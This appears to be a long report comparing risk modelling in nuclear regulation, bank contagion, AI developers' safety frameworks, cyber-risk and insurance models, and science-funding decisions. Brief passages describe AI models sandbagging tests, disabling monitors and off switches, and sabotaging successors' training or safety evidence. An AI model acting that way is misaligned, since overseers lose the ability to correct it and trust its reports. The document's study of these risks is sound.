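On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The emergency generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded most of them, along with the electrical equipment that distributed their power. Three reactor cores then melted.

Multiplying the failure rates of separate generators gives almost no information about the risk of an event that disables them all at once. Suppose a flood big enough to disable all the backup power comes once in 1,000 years. The chance of core damage from floods alone is then about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the US benchmark. Adding generators in the same basement would not reduce that risk, but putting one somewhere else could. At Fukushima, a single air-cooled generator on higher ground kept running and supplied reactors 5 and 6, which survived.

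The flood also struck several reactors at once, and explosions and radiation at one hampered work on its neighbours. A goal set per reactor can miss this dependence even if each reactor's assessment is sound.

The US health goals also leave out most of the damage. More than 150,000 people left their homes after the Fukushima accident, but nobody there died of acute radiation sickness, so an identical accident would add nothing to the "prompt death" measure. The NRC debated counting contaminated land and lost property but left both out of the 1986 goals.

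In 2012, the NRC ordered US plants to keep portable pumps and generators for accidents that disable the installed ones. It classed the order as necessary for adequate protection, so plants could not use a cost-benefit calculation to avoid it. Japan also imposed much stricter requirements, but in 2026 it was still discussing whether to formally adopt numerical safety goals.

### How the nuclear rules changed in 2025 and 2026

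In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The order called for final rules within 18 months, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*.

The most important change for risk modelling was Part 53, an optional new route to a reactor licence that began with a 2019 law and took effect on 29 April 2026. Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* explains that risk assessment largely complemented the older licensing rules, but is central to classifying safety equipment and planning for emergencies under Part 53. Applicants' assessments should also cover accidents that affect several reactor modules.

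Part 53 keeps some fixed requirements. *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists a 25-rem limit on the radiation dose near the plant in a design-basis accident. That dose is about 80 times what an American receives from natural sources in a year. For other accidents, applicants may not rely on a single safeguard. But Part 53 drops the older list of general design criteria and the specific assessment of aircraft impacts. Applicants are expected to analyse the hazards of their own designs instead.

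The rule does not require applicants to use the 1986 health goals either. They may propose their own risk measures and targets. When a member of the public asked for a number for acceptable risk, the NRC (2026) refused to give one in its reply to comments on the rule. Elsewhere in that document, it explained that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough".

Part 53 therefore gives models more influence while weakening the common standard for judging their results. That may suit unfamiliar designs, for which rules written for water-cooled reactors make little sense. But it also gives developers more room to choose a model and a target that their design can meet, so independent review becomes more important.

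In November 2026, the NRC announced a rule narrowing the role of the advisory committee that drafted the first safety goals. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will focus on novel designs and the issues that matter most for safety. Its chairman supported the change.

Other changes also favour speed. In July, the NRC (2026) proposed letting existing and future plants use more risk-based alternatives to traditional requirements. In October, it finalised a rule that makes it easier for commercial applicants to rely on the Energy and War Departments' earlier approvals of demonstration reactors. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) warned that the reforms must not undermine public confidence in the NRC's independence.

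### Contagion between banks

Banks lend to one another, so a loss at one can cause a loss at the next. Suppose banks A, B and C each have €5 billion of capital, meaning that each bank's assets exceed its debts by that amount. B has lent A €10 billion, and C has lent B €8 billion.

| Event | Loss | Capital left |
|---|---|---|
| A's property loans go bad | A loses €7 billion | −€2 billion: A fails |
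| B gets back 40% of its loan to A | B loses €6 billion | −€1 billion: B fails |
| C gets back 50% of its loan to B | C loses €4 billion | €1 billion |
| A and B's bonds go on sale in a hurry and prices fall 5%; C owns €30 billion of the same bonds | C loses €1.5 billion | −€0.5 billion: C fails |

C had never lent to A or bought a bad property loan. With €7 billion of capital, B would have survived A's failure with €1 billion left and could have repaid C in full. B's original capital would also have been enough if B had recovered 60% of its loan to A instead of 40%. A regulator can require more capital in advance, but nobody knows the recovery rate until after the bankruptcy.

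### Surcharges and stress tests

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, introduced a capital surcharge for those whose failure would do the most damage. The surcharge depends on a score with five equally weighted factors: a bank's size, its links with other financial firms, how hard its services would be to replace, its complexity and its cross-border business. A bank's score is its average share, across these factors, of the total for the world's large banks, measured in hundredths of a percentage point.

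A bank with 3% of the total in every category scores 300. The surcharge starts at 1% for a score of 130, rises to 1.5% at 230 and can reach 3.5%. It applies to "risk-weighted" assets, in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. A bank with a score of 300 and €1 trillion of such assets would therefore need another €15 billion of capital.

Regulators used expected loss to help decide how large the surcharges should be. If a large bank's failure would do three times as much damage as an ordinary bank's, the large bank should be a third as likely to fail. Regulators used records of past bank losses to estimate how much capital that would take. In its version of the calculation, the US Federal Reserve estimated relative damage from scores like the one above, without simulating one bank bringing down another.

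Stress tests do use a model, but mostly of a single cause that hits many banks at once. The regulator describes a severe recession, with high unemployment and falling house prices, and estimates each bank's losses. Under a rule the Federal Reserve adopted in 2020, the result directly determines part of the bank's capital requirement. For example, if a bank's capital would fall from 12% to 9% of risk-weighted assets in the test and it plans to pay dividends worth 0.5%, it needs a buffer of 3.5%. Adding the basic minimum of 4.5% and a surcharge of 1.5% gives a requirement of 9.5%.

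The largest trading banks also have to assume that the firm whose default would hurt them most goes bankrupt. This assumption covers one link of a cascade. In the three-bank example, such a test could show B's loss on its loan to A, but C's test would not trace the losses back to A's property loans.

### Why regulators preferred indicators to simulated cascades

The Basel Committee considered using models of contagion to set the surcharges but judged the models too immature to give reliable results. In 2008, regulators often did not know which firms owed money to which. The three-bank example shows that even with that information, a model's results would still depend heavily on guesses about recovery rates and hurried sales.

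Other models estimate the danger from movements in banks' share prices. They are fitted mostly to ordinary bad days, which come several times a year, whereas a typical rich country has a systemic banking crisis about once every 43 years.

It is also unclear whether more links between banks make the system safer. In some network models, links at first make it safer because they spread a loss thinly over many banks, but beyond a certain density they spread failure instead. The surcharge formula, however, counts every additional link as added risk.

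Simple indicators were still a reasonable choice, because a bank will find it harder to dispute its own balance sheet than the assumptions in a simulation, which it can contest for years. But banks can lower their scores by shrinking certain positions just before the measurement date, which does little to reduce the damage their failure would do.

The indicators also missed a cascade in March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank was far too small for a surcharge, but after customers withdrew US$42 billion in one day, US authorities feared contagion enough to protect all its deposits. Credit Suisse, which did have a surcharge, met its capital requirements that month but still needed a rescue takeover because customers were leaving.

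In financial regulation, simulations have shaped regulators' understanding more than they have directly shaped decisions. The Bank of England's system-wide exercise of 2023–24, for example, examined how banks, insurers and funds might worsen a market shock by reacting to it, rather than giving individual firms a pass or fail.

### How far AI and biotechnology meet the same conditions

In nuclear power and banking, small failures are common enough to measure. Generators fail tests and borrowers default every month. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens also have accidents, and US rules require them to report releases of the most dangerous pathogens. Those reports can help estimate the chance of an escape, but they are much less useful for estimating whether an engineered virus would then spread around the world. Past accidents provide hardly any evidence about deliberate attacks.

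AI systems fail often too, but Touzet and colleagues stress that there is little historical data on the harm these systems might cause. One model's failures may not predict those of its successor. Unlike a diesel generator, an AI model may also deliberately underperform in tests.

Much of the data in nuclear power and banking exists because a regulator can demand it. The NRC can refuse a licence, and bank supervisors can restrict dividends. Biotechnology regulators have comparable powers over some laboratories and pathogens, but not over every place where someone could do dangerous work. The European Union's AI code of practice calls on companies that sign it to model systemic risks, but Touzet and colleagues still list as open questions who should do the modelling, who should audit it and how much risk to tolerate.

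Regulators can set limits on things inspectors can check, instead of on the probability of catastrophe. Banks have to meet a capital ratio, which an inspector can calculate from their accounts. Biosafety levels similarly prescribe equipment and procedures for each class of pathogen. The NRC adopted its nuclear safety goals 11 years after the Reactor Safety Study, and its policy describes them as "goals", not limits. Risk thresholds have been proposed for AI, but no number is generally accepted. A limit on something inspectors can measure would probably be easier to agree on and enforce than a limit on the chance of human extinction.

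The hardest condition for AI to meet is the use of fixed requirements alongside probabilities. Touzet and colleagues found this combination in all five industries they examined. An airliner, for instance, must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. Engineers can demonstrate this because they understand how the aircraft works. Developers of today's AI models lack a comparable understanding of how their models work, so they cannot give the same kind of guarantee about a model's behaviour. Touzet and colleagues want more research on provably safe AI systems.

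Until such systems exist, regulators could set fixed requirements for the safeguards around a model, such as controls on its network access and a means of shutting it down. This would be more like requiring a containment building than certifying the reactor core. The safeguards would have to be independent of the model. If an AI system could disable both its monitor and its off switch, multiplying their failure rates to estimate the chance that both fail would repeat the mistake of treating generators in the same flooded basement as independent.

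## How technology companies and their insurers use risk estimates

Unlike nuclear operators, who need a licence before they start up a reactor, AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough, although laws increasingly require them to assess the risk first. They have to decide whether to start a project, train a larger model or release it, who may use it, and when to stop.

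Developers commit the most money to a model before training it, when they know least about its risks and can only extrapolate from earlier models. They can test the model once it exists, and after release they can also see how people misuse it. By then, they may have fewer ways to respond. A company can restrict or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it cannot recall the copies.

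### Three safety frameworks

The largest developers have published frameworks in which they specify in advance which test results should lead to which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. The table compares Anthropic's current policy with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

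| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers safeguards | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, to sabotage, or to automate research | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, AI research and resisting human control |
| How it treats severity | Catastrophe described in words | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Severe harm", described in words |
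| Maximum acceptable probability | None | None | None |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it significantly helps people with a basic technical education to make and use an existing type of weapon. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new type without recruiting one of the world's leading specialists, of whom Anthropic suggests there are hundreds.

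A model can cross the research threshold by doubling the pace of AI progress. If better chips and better algorithms normally each bring a threefold gain in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the pace, two years of progress happen in one, and the gain is about 81-fold.

All three companies ask their staff to judge how likely harm is. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must analyse the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. When it introduced these reports, Anthropic (2026) said that they "quantify risk", but its policy does not require them to include a probability.

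Anthropic's policy covers cascades, mostly within AI development. A model that secretly altered its successor's training, or tampered with evidence about its safety, might do no immediate damage but make a later catastrophe much more likely. Automated research could also bring on all the other threats sooner, which makes it a shared cause of them.

OpenAI's framework tracks a danger only if, among other conditions, the harm would be sudden or impossible to undo. This could leave out a slow cascade, such as a spreading food shortage that governments had time to stop. None of the three frameworks includes a method for tracing how damage spreads from one kind of infrastructure to another, such as from a hacked power grid to hospitals and banks.

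### Capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare these with risk thresholds in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*. A risk threshold for AI might be that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a certain number of percentage points.

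Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they directly limit harm, which is what people care about. A company could apply the same limit to cyberattacks and to pandemics, and spend its safety budget where it reduces harm the most. But companies cannot yet estimate these risks reliably, and they have a commercial interest in finding them low. Capabilities are easier to test. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies choose risk thresholds first, use them to set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators would ultimately have the most legitimacy to set the risk thresholds.

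The second step, deriving a capability threshold from an acceptable level of risk, is the weak point. It requires a company to know how many people would misuse the model, how good the defences are and how much damage would follow. If the company cannot estimate these things, it ends up choosing the threshold by judgement.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues also object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) that separate capability thresholds don't account for the combined effect of several capabilities. Suppose a crime has two difficult steps, each with a 10% chance of success, so that 1% of attempts succeed. A model that raises the chance at one step to 50% makes the crime five times as likely to succeed. A model that does this at both steps makes it 25 times as likely, even if each capability stays below its own threshold.

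Aviation has the data to use a risk threshold. US rules allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours, or 114,155 years of nonstop flight by one aircraft. Engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts, as they do for reactors.

AI developers struggle to measure even capabilities. Anthropic's first policy set a safety margin for its tests equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence. In February 2026 it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling out a crossing was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

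### SaferAI's model of cybercrime

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, has tried to supply the missing risk estimates. Its method has six steps. Analysts choose the scenarios, break each one down into factors that somebody can estimate, and estimate what the risk would be without AI. They then choose tests of AI ability, ask experts how much each level of ability would change each factor, and combine the answers in a computer simulation.

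Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The most fully documented is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals lock a company's files, steal copies and demand payment. The risk without AI is a product of four factors:

10 criminal groups × 200 attempts a year × 6.4% success × US$0.8 million ≈ US$102 million a year

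The modellers estimate the number of groups from a series of rough shares. They start with about 700 partners of ransomware gangs and assume that 200 are organised groups of about ten people. They estimate that 40% of these groups attack companies of the right size, that 40% of those both lock and steal data, and that 29% of the remainder break in by the route that the scenario describes, which leaves about ten groups. The plausible range is 1 to 40 groups, which would put the yearly loss between US$10 million and US$410 million if the other factors stayed the same.

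The modelled damage per attack consists of about US$165,000 in ransom, averaged over victims who pay and victims who don't, and US$650,000 in recovery costs. The modellers checked the ransom figure against outside data. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the trade earned as much as the members of these ten groups, ransoms would total about US$600 million a year, compared with a published estimate of US$813 million for 2024. This check is useful, but it does not test the recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the modelled damage.

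To estimate the effect of AI, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The ransomware model alone required 50 estimates from each of them, so for the other eight scenarios SaferAI used a language model playing five different experts. It had the language model estimate the ransomware scenario too, with these results:

| AI available to the criminals | 5th percentile | Most likely yearly loss | 95th percentile |
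|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | US$8.8 million | US$103 million | US$1.7 billion |
| A system that can do every task in the tests | US$30 million | US$196 million | US$2.9 billion |

The US$103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution and the US$102 million above is a simple multiplication, so their similarity does not show that AI made no difference. Within the table, the most likely loss nearly doubles as AI improves, but the top of each row's range is about 100 to 200 times the bottom.

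The human experts expected a much larger increase than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of criminals were up to 70% lower.

AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the view of the experts, who were simulated by a language model, that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to a flaw in the estimates. The simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the figures they started from, which cut off the rare large losses and lowered the average. A company that relied on the espionage result might relax a safeguard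 because of this flaw.

No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios. The four factors multiply, so if AI raised each by half, the loss would be about five times as large.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but they think the results can still help defenders set priorities. They also think that publishing each number lets critics identify the one they dispute. In the methodology paper, they report giving a reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified. The reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of past attacks for comparison.

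### Dependence between the steps

The method handles dependence between the steps of a single attack well. As in an event tree, experts estimate each step's chance of success assuming the previous step succeeded.

Dependence between the four factors is harder to account for. If AI makes attacks more successful, more criminals will probably take them up, but Murray and colleagues say they do not measure this link. Suppose AI tools are equally likely to be useless to criminals, leaving ten groups with a 6.4% success rate, or to be effective, tripling both figures. If each group made 200 attempts a year, there would be 128 successful attacks a year in the first case and 1,152 in the second, an average of 640. An analyst who multiplied the average number of groups (20) by 200 attempts and the average success rate (12.8%) would get 512, which is a fifth too low.

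SaferAI's simulation avoids part of this error. In each run it takes all the factors from the same expert, so it combines that expert's estimate of the number of criminals with their own estimate of how often the criminals succeed. It also ties every factor to the assumed level of AI ability.

The model includes only the victim's own losses, which is a larger omission for cascades. Suppose one successful attack in 1,000 stops a supplier to hundreds of other companies and costs those companies US$5 billion in total. That adds US$5 million to the average damage per successful attack, six times what the model includes. With 128 successful attacks a year, such an event would happen about once every eight years, so several years of records could easily include none.

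Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risks with rare, extreme losses, and want these modelled separately. They do not claim that it suits diffuse harms that cascade over time, such as disruption of the labour market. They also suggest linking models. One of the nine covers criminals who steal and sell passwords, and its output could feed into the ransomware model. This would be a first step towards modelling a cascade, but it would not cover effects beyond the first company attacked.

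Another weakness is that SaferAI had no good test of negotiating skill, so it used a benchmark that includes code-breaking puzzles to predict how well AI would help criminals extract a ransom. SaferAI also assumed in its models that defenders do not improve their defences and that criminals can get past a developer's safeguards, so a developer deciding whether to add a safeguard would have to estimate its effect separately.

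### What firms promise when rivals may not wait

Anthropic promised in its earlier policies safeguards that would keep risk acceptable regardless of what other companies did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called this a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced that commitment with a list of measures Anthropic plans to take itself and a more demanding list that it recommends for the whole industry but will not follow alone.

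Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. It says that if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Under its own framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided it publicly acknowledges the change and keeps its protections stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that the value of its safeguards to society depends on how widely other developers adopt similar ones.

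This reasoning depends on marginal risk, the risk that one company adds to what already exists. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models, a terrorist needs only one, and the chance of a catastrophe is 2% while at least one is available. If one company withdraws its model, the chance stays at 2%. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its own marginal risk is zero, although withdrawing all five models would eliminate the 2% risk. In a fault tree, the five models would be inputs to an OR gate.

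Anthropic's policy includes some protection against abuse of this argument. If the argument is a major reason for a decision to go ahead, the company must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and get explicit approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees its mission. The company also promises to acknowledge when the absolute risk is high, even if its own contribution is small.

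The policy still commits Anthropic to delaying, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close and has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold. A company loses least by delaying when it is far ahead. The commitment does not apply in a close race, where the pressure to cut corners is greatest, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

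GovAI considered it better on balance for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both views can be right, since the new policy may describe Anthropic's behaviour more accurately and the episode also shows that a company can remove a voluntary limit when that limit begins to matter.

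A company can also keep a model for internal use instead of releasing it. This protects the public from misuse, but it does little to prevent sabotage if the company uses the same model for research. Anthropic expects the near-term risk of sabotage to come mostly from models used extensively inside AI companies, because these models could interfere with how their successors are trained. Anthropic's policy requires an analysis within 30 days of the company determining that an internal model poses a significantly greater risk of sabotage than the models it has already reported on.

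### Whether any estimate changed a decision

Two AI releases are good evidence that companies use capability tests directly in their decisions. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as having "High" biological capability without definite evidence that it did. Both companies had published their rules before they tested the models, and the results led to safeguards that the models would not otherwise have needed.

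The companies made these decisions because they could not rule out that a model had a given capability, and they did not need to calculate the probability of a catastrophe. This reasoning is closer to the precautionary principle than to a comparison of expected losses. Anthropic did the same in another area when it found it hard to rule out that a model had reached the research threshold, and committed to publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its more capable models.

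Risk modelling has had some conceptual use. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to more closely match the chain of events it was worried about. The threshold now depends on whether the model could replace scarce experts, so it concerns the step in the chain that currently stops an attacker.

Staff members' personal estimates, such as Evan Hubinger's of more than 10%, have had no visible effect of this kind. A company that took that figure literally and applied any of the decision rules used for dams or aircraft would have to stop. Under its policy, Anthropic instead considers whether the benefits justify the risk and whether others would go ahead anyway, so a high estimate does not by itself require it to stop.

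### Losses that strike many clients at once

Insurers have a stronger financial reason than developers to estimate correctly how much failures depend on one another. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing US$1 million because of a faulty AI system. The faults could be unrelated, or the companies could all use the same model, in which case a single fault would affect them all.

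| | Unrelated faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | US$10 million | US$10 million |
| Most years | About 10 claims | No claims |
| Loss in a 1-in-100 year | About US$18 million | US$1 billion |

The average is the same in both columns, so a premium based on it would also be the same. An insurer with US$50 million would almost certainly survive indefinitely in the first case. In the second, it would probably have many profitable years and then go bankrupt without paying most of its clients.

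Insurers use the term "accumulation" for the risk that a single failure will cause many clients to claim at once. To estimate it, they list the cloud services, software and AI models that their clients depend on. They then suppose that one provider fails, estimate what share of clients would be affected and how much each would lose, and add up the claims. Much of the difficulty is in compiling the list, because clients may not know everything they depend on. A hotel, for example, may not know which AI model its booking software uses, especially if the software company buys the service from another company.

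The estimated probability of a loss matters as much as the total. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, which sets the threshold at a 0.5% chance per year. If the insurer in the example estimates the chance of the shared fault at 0.6% a year, it needs capital for a loss of US$1 billion. If it estimates 0.4%, the fault falls outside the test and the insurer needs only enough capital for an ordinary bad year. The insurer can't use claims records to choose between these estimates, because the fault has never happened.

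A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest US companies US$5.4 billion and that insurance covered only 10% to 20% of this. Insurers coped partly because this share was so small.

### Exclusions and AI policies in 2026

An insurer can limit its losses from a single event that affects many customers by capping each policy, buying insurance of its own or refusing to cover certain causes. Such exclusions became common for cyberattacks after NotPetya, a destructive program that spread in 2017 from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. The drug maker Merck claimed about US$1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for war, but courts in New Jersey ruled that the exclusion did not apply.

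Lloyd's of London told its insurers that, from 2023, their standalone cyber policies must exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. Clients therefore keep their cover for a contained attack but may lose it if the attack cascades through a whole country.

Many older insurance policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI losses, so an insurer may already be covering them without having charged for them. Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions.

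Other insurers sell policies for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, working with Lloyd's insurers, covers losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with audits against its own safety standard. These products suit failures that happen one client at a time, such as a chatbot wrongly promising customers a refund, because such failures soon produce enough claims for insurers to set a price.

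### Pairing scenario writers with underwriters

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to price events that have no claims record. They contrast AI with medicines. Regulators who worry that a new drug will damage the liver know what liver damage looks like and only need to find out how often the drug causes it. With AI, people may not have imagined the harms whose probabilities they need to estimate.

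Under the proposal, one team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes. Insurance underwriters then independently estimate how often each would happen and what it would cost. Decision-makers combine the results, and the teams repeat the process. Each round moves some events from "unimagined" to "imagined but not yet observed".

The simplest version of their model adds up the losses from events that arrive at random. An analyst who counted only past AI catastrophes would find none and put the expected loss at zero. Suppose the teams add two scenarios, a US$20 billion loss that happens once in 500 years and a US$100 billion loss that happens once in 5,000. The first adds US$40 million a year to the expected loss and the second adds US$20 million, for a total of US$60 million a year.

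Adding the scenarios together assumes that they are separate. If the larger disaster grows out of the smaller one, the first stage of the damage is counted twice. The random-arrival model also assumes that one event does not make the next more likely. Modeling a cascade would require one of the far more complicated models that Carpenter and colleagues note are possible.

US terrorism insurance provides a precedent. The government requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta. The exercise specifies the place, time and wind direction, and insurers work out how many of the buildings and workers they insure would be affected.

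The precedent supports only half of the proposal. In that exercise, the government supplies the attack scenario and the insurers estimate its cost, but they do not have to estimate its likelihood. They can estimate the cost because they know what they have insured. For an unprecedented AI disaster, underwriters would have to judge the likelihood with no more data than the forecasters had in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

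Carpenter and colleagues want the stories to describe many causes and many measures that might have prevented the damage. This would help a company find a safeguard it had overlooked. Detail can also mislead, because people often think a specific, vivid story is more likely than the broader event it exemplifies. That is a good reason to keep the writers separate from the underwriters, as the proposal does. The underwriters might also reject some frightening stories, so the process could lower estimates as well as raise them.

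### How far premiums can steer developers

An insurer can reward safety by charging safer clients less. If a monitoring system would cut a client's expected loss from US$2 million a year to US$1 million, the insurer could take up to US$1 million off the annual premium, and the client would gain by installing the system if it cost less per year than the discount. Insurers can also refuse to cover a company that fails an audit. A blunter option is to exclude losses caused by AI, which leaves them with the company that uses it. That company may then demand a guarantee from the developer or choose another product.

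This works only for losses the developer would have to pay. Suppose a developer worth US$10 billion runs a 0.1% yearly risk of a catastrophe that would cost the world US$1 trillion. The expected loss to the world is US$1 billion a year, but the developer cannot lose more than its US$10 billion, so its expected loss is US$10 million a year. Halving the risk would be worth US$500 million a year to the world but only US$5 million to the developer.

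Insurance would reflect even less of the danger, because little cover is available. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to US$300 million for emerging AI risks, although one of its sources said the amount was much lower. With US$300 million of cover, halving the same risk would save the insurer US$150,000 a year in expected claims, and a discount of that size would not persuade a company to delay a model worth billions.

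Insurers also need a measurement that is associated with lower losses. SaferAI's model could eventually help price ransomware cover, since new claims would soon show whether its estimates were too high or too low. But an insurer that charged too little for catastrophe cover might not find out for decades, and would meanwhile win customers from more careful competitors.

A government could make more insurance available by promising to pay part of the largest losses, as the United States did when insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the September 2001 attacks. But unless the government charged developers according to their risk, premiums would reflect only the share of losses that insurers kept, so the largest cascades would have the least effect on the price.

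## How philanthropies and public funders use risk estimates

Philanthropies and governments can pay for protection against losses too large for any developer or insurer to cover. Unlike insurers, they have no claims to check their risk judgments against, so they depend heavily on estimates when deciding what to fund.

### Whether faster science is worth the danger

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asks whether a philanthropist should pay to speed up science. He was then a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Faster science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also bring forward the day when small groups can engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature. Clancy calls the period after that day the "time of perils". He compares a world in which science continues with one in which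 it stops for a year, delaying both the benefits and the danger.

His simplest version follows one family. A child is born just as the time of perils begins, and everyone then has an extra chance d of dying each year. Another year of science means one more year of that danger. If the child dies, the grandchild will never exist, so the danger threatens two lifetimes. Only the grandchild lives late enough to benefit, through higher income (x) and longer life (y), each measured as a share of lifetime wellbeing. The costs and benefits balance when

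2d = x + y

Clancy estimates that a year of science raises all later incomes by 0.25%, which adds about 0.125% to lifetime wellbeing. Better health adds another 0.261%. The break-even value of d is therefore about 0.19% a year, which would mean roughly one and a half times the world's 2021 excess deaths from Covid-19 every year.

In the full model, Clancy adds a delay of 20 years before science becomes technology and another 54 before that technology reaches the average person, while an engineered virus could cross the world in weeks. He also assumes a 2% chance each year that the world will change so much that past trends are no longer a guide, so distant benefits count for less. With his more realistic account of health, the break-even value falls to 0.13%.

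Clancy used forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether the real danger is above or below that value. The organisers had not asked for d, so he calculated it from the median forecasts of the chance that an engineered pandemic would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2030, 2050 and 2100. He had to make several assumptions, such as that a pandemic killing between 1% and 10% of people would kill 2% on average. The expert figures come from only 14 biosecurity specialists.

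| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra risk of death per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Risk of extinction per year | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |
| Value of US$1 spent on science, leaving out extinction | 68 | 48 |
| Value of the future above which a pause is better | About 19,000 years | 95 years |

In the third row, a value of 1 equals the benefit of giving US$1 to someone who earns US$50,000 a year. Even the risk of death that the experts forecast is less than a third of the break-even value, so as long as no pandemic ends civilisation, science is a very good investment under either forecast.

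### What would reverse the answer

Counting extinction changes the result. The last row of the table measures the lost future in years of the present wellbeing of everyone alive.

If the superforecasters are right, a year of science in Clancy's model is worth about 11 days of that wellbeing, but the extra year of danger carries a 1-in-625,000 chance of losing the whole future. The gain and the expected loss are equal if the future is worth about 19,000 years. On the experts' figures, the gain is about 8 days and the chance is 1 in 4,375, so they are equal at only 95 years. A philanthropist who expects humanity to have another thousand good years would therefore speed up science on the superforecasters' figures and pause it on the experts'.

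Other inputs matter less, or favour faster science. If the time of perils began immediately, the break-even risk of death in Clancy's simpler model would fall only from 0.155% to 0.132%. If scientists have already made the dangerous discoveries, a pause cannot delay the danger, and faster science is better at any level of risk. Faster science could also shorten the time of perils by producing defences sooner. Clancy gives the example of how quickly researchers turned to Covid-19.

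Clancy puts the chance that the experts are right at 25%, the chance that it is not too late at 50%, and the chance that faster science cannot bring the world to safety sooner at 50%. Multiplied together, these give about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. He recommends that funders treat faster science and lower risk as separate goals and fund both.

He acknowledges that the losses in that 6% could outweigh the gains in the other 94%, but declines to calculate this because he distrusts models so far from experience. Using his numbers, the expected loss in the bad 6% exceeds the expected gain from science if the future is worth more than about 2,000 years. But his numbers also imply another 6% chance that the experts are right and faster science reduces the danger. That could cancel the loss, depending on how much sooner the defences would arrive, which nobody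 has estimated.

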